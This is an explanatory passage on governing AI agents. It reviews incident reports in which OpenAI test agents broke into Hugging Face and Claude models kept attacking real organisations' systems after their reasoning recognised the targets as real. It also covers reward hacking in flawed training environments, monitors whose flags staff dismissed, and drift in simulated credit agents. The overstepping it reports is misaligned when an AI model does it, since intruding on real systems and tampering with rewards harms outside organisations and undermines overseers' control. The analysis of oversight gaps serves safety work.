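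| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders to a test | They began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and started containing the agents |

The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, more than six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the advice to let the test continue. The agents were identified as the cause 55 days after the first warning.

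The three early warnings failed in different ways. In May, a team noticed something that incident leaders apparently did not understand until much later. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July these leaders were still unaware of the significance of earlier signs that agents were communicating with one another. A shared escalation path should close this kind of gap.

On 27 June, the warning reached people who could advise stopping the test, but they decided that stopping wasn't necessary, so a better contact list would not have helped. Because the test was measuring hacking ability, suspicious activity may have looked normal to them. An agreed rule that certain behaviour always stops a test might have changed the decision, provided the staff recognised that the rule applied.

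The stop in July worked, and OpenAI repaired the flaws that had led to the outage, but agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. If those deciding whether to resume had considered the May observation, they might have asked why the agents kept getting out, as well as how they had done it this time.

The final shutdown also took longer than first reported. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research models' family had been shut down, but OpenAI later found another version, which was little used, and stopped it on 29 July. A complete register of running models might have revealed it sooner.

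OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now defining which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If the teams alerted cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a warning is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test continued.

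The rule will reduce testing time. If 40 serious alerts arrive in a month, staff cannot clear ten of them in time, and each pause lasts six hours, researchers lose 60 hours of testing. That would give researchers a reason to declare doubtful alerts false. OpenAI gives no figures for false alarms. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security more than a day before the break-in, but it made that assessment after learning what to look for.

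Warnings can also be useful outside the company that receives them. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. An earlier disclosure, on 21 July, had led another company to examine its own tests.

### A misunderstanding with a testing partner

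Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a partner that evaluates AI models. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, but Anthropic had told the models it had none. Neither company knew about the error. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

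Anthropic acted within hours of finding the problem. The delay came earlier, when the second premise failed. Nobody at Anthropic, Irregular or either of those two organisations recognised a warning for up to three months, so an escalation path could not have helped during that time.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. The paper doesn't give the sample size. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six runs, and the review would still have come after the intrusion.

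More layers would help if they failed independently. Two layers that each miss one problem in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. But if Anthropic had told a monitoring system that the environment had no internet access, the monitor might have treated real websites as simulated, just as the models did. Both layers would then have failed because of the same mistake. A separate check on the network connection would have been more useful.

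Anthropic also believes the models' alignment was at fault, meaning that their behaviour departed from what the company intended. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure. By the end of August it had also identified two problems with the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In all four runs involving one organisation, the model's recorded reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued. In a different incident, a newer model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The comparison is weak because the scenarios differed, and the investigation is still under way, but the evidence so far suggests that better coordination between departments would address only part of the problem.

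### A month-long freeze

Before anyone knew about these incidents, Anthropic had tried a large change review of its own. The company trains models partly in simulated environments, where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Some environments have flaws that let a model earn the reward without doing the task. By spring 2026, staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them.

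In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. Every repaired environment had to pass certification again before another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair.

The freeze set a clear stop and a condition for restarting, but it didn't catch everything. Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the flaws stayed in training longer than they should have. A warning had reached someone with authority to act on it, as at OpenAI on 27 June, who misjudged it. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer could similarly require a second person to check a sample of dismissed alerts.

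Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. Its evidence comes from a model it deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards, while several of the company's public models did nothing comparable. The experiment supports a link between flawed environments and harmful behaviour. It doesn't show what would have happened without the freeze, because Anthropic had no similar model trained over the same period with no freeze.

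### The missing comparison

Both companies' accounts describe failed handovers, in which information did not reach the right people or did not lead them to act. The accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, because the companies had little reason to invent embarrassing facts. However, each company had an interest in presenting its new controls as the solution.

The accounts cannot show that shared checkpoints would have prevented the harm, because they start from incidents that went badly and describe warnings identified afterward. If on-call staff saw 500 similar alerts in a year and 499 were harmless, the decision on 27 June would look more reasonable than it does in a timeline that ends with a break-in. Companies with excellent shared procedures may also have had similar incidents that nobody published.

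Secure isolation might also have worked better than shared checkpoints, because it would have kept the agents off the internet without any coordination between departments. Both companies are strengthening isolation as well as their procedures, so a year without incidents wouldn't show which change had helped.

A company could get better evidence from drills. The retailer could stage a double-payment fault in a test copy of the refund agent and measure how long the service desk takes to get it stopped. It could give a one-page list of limits and contacts to half the shifts, chosen at random, and compare the times to see whether the list helped, at least with faults of that kind.

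### Testing rules in an agent's instructions

One recent experiment does have a comparison group, though it tests a much narrower form of governance. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, gave agents 75 simulated healthcare tasks, 25 each in prior authorisation (asking an insurer to approve treatment), utilisation management (the insurer's review of requests) and care management. They ran the same model with and without a written procedure at the start of each task. The procedure, about 5,200 characters long, covered how to work and which decisions not to make alone. A task counted as a success only if the simulated records passed every required check afterwards.

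| Model and task | Success without the procedure | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, two kinds of task | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

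The procedure could also make performance worse. Gemini's average partial score for utilisation management fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Johnson and Naimi conclude that a long procedure helps only if the model has spare capacity. For Qwen3.6, a one-sentence instruction to confirm that each change had been saved worked better than the full procedure, with four successes out of 20. Opus 4.8 also did better with more specific guidance: a description of what a finished case required, based on that case's own policy and public standards, raised its success in prior authorisation to 17 of 25 on a single attempt.

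The samples are small, with mostly one attempt per task, and the difference between two and four successes out of 20 could easily be chance. Johnson and Naimi, who wrote the framework they were testing, call the results exploratory. More importantly, the experiment measured whether agents finished tasks correctly and did not include human approval, so it provides no evidence on whether checkpoints shared between departments limit harm.

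It does offer a practical warning about writing governance into an agent's instructions. After a few incidents, each function might want to add a paragraph to the refund agent's prompt, and these additions could make the agent worse. The instruction "Check whether the first payment succeeded before trying again" addresses the double-payment fault directly, and the payment system should enforce that check anyway.

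### When every agent passes its own checks

The second premise depends on someone seeing a warning, but harm can build up while every agent stays within its limits. The policies on sequences of actions discussed earlier can catch some combinations of steps. Unfair results across thousands of customers are harder to see because each decision may look acceptable on its own.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the bank Santander, simulated 200 automated components that approve or refuse credit. The applicants came from two groups that were equally creditworthy on average, but one group had thin credit files, so the estimates for its members were less certain. Each component lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

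final score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

If caution is 0.3, about where the simulation began, two applicants with the same estimate of 0.6 can get different decisions. An uncertainty of 0.30 gives the first a final score of 0.51, while an uncertainty of 0.65 gives the second about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first applicant gets credit. The check on each component tested only whether applicants with the same final score got the same decision, and every component passed it every time.

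The components then became more cautious as they responded to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no check failed. When the researchers added a monitor that compared the groups and reduced the authority of the most cautious components, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

The simulation shows that such a failure is possible but isn't meant to estimate its size in real lending. Its monitor measured the gap perfectly and immediately. A real bank might lack reliable data on which applicants belong to each group, and would have to decide how much business to give up to correct the gap.

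They also tested an earlier kind of warning, which compares what agents are doing with what the organisation expected:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. M₂ is 1 if the observed mix of decisions exactly matches the expected mix, and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a simulation where harmless behaviour shifted before prohibited behaviour increased, this measure gave a median warning of 65 time steps before a violation, compared with 12 from counting prohibited actions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the simulation to have that early shift, so the measure may do no better than counting where violations appear suddenly.

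M₂ also needs interpretation. Suppose the retailer expects its agent to pay 80% of claims, refuse 10% and pass 10% to clerks. If the agent instead pays 60% and refuses 30%, refusals have tripled, but M₂ is still about 0.95, which looks reassuring. Product and compliance would have to use past data to agree on an alarm level, and they would probably understand "refusals have tripled" more quickly than a value of M₂.

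The retailer could have a similar problem if it used three agents. One might send refund claims from new customers to a clerk, a second might rate new customers as more likely to commit fraud, and a third might answer them last. Each rule is defensible, but together they could leave honest new customers waiting two weeks for a $30 refund. The owner of each agent would see it working as intended, so someone, probably in compliance, should be responsible for comparing results across groups of customers.

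### Agents that cross company boundaries

A company can stop only the agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents interact with unknown parties on the open internet, with no common authority. A company can see and stop less in each successive setting.

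A courier's agent might tell the retailer's refund agent which parcels customers have returned, then start confirming returns that never happened. The retailer can stop its own payments, but it cannot inspect or repair the courier's agent, and its service desk might not know whom to call.

For shared environments, Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on a joint incident plan before anything goes wrong, requiring participants to report incidents to one another, and testing their agents together. They also recommend defining important terms in advance, since "returned" might mean "collected" to the courier and "back in the warehouse" to the retailer.

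They also suggest a clearance period, during which either side can cancel a transaction. If the retailer held refunds for 24 hours and noticed the courier's error after six, it could cancel the false refunds before paying them. Honest customers would also wait an extra day, so the retailer might hold only refunds that depend on the courier's reports.

One of their examples shows why this matters even if nobody's agent is faulty. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could reverse the purchase. Here the seller may already have acted on it, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

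Anthropic's incidents involved a similar boundary. Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to common practices. According to Anthropic, these include checking before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, stating what is in and out of scope, and monitoring continuously so that someone can end a test that goes out of scope. The isolation check directly addresses the misunderstanding with Irregular, as long as both companies know which of them is responsible for it.

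A company can also enter the third setting unintentionally. Reid and colleagues point out that a customer may use an AI agent to deal with a company's agent. Hundreds of customers' agents might be testing different explanations to see which ones win a refund, while the retailer thinks it governs the whole refund process. The retailer has no incident plan with those customers and cannot stop their agents. It can only limit its own agent, so the $50 cap in the payment system is more useful than any agreement between departments about whom to call.
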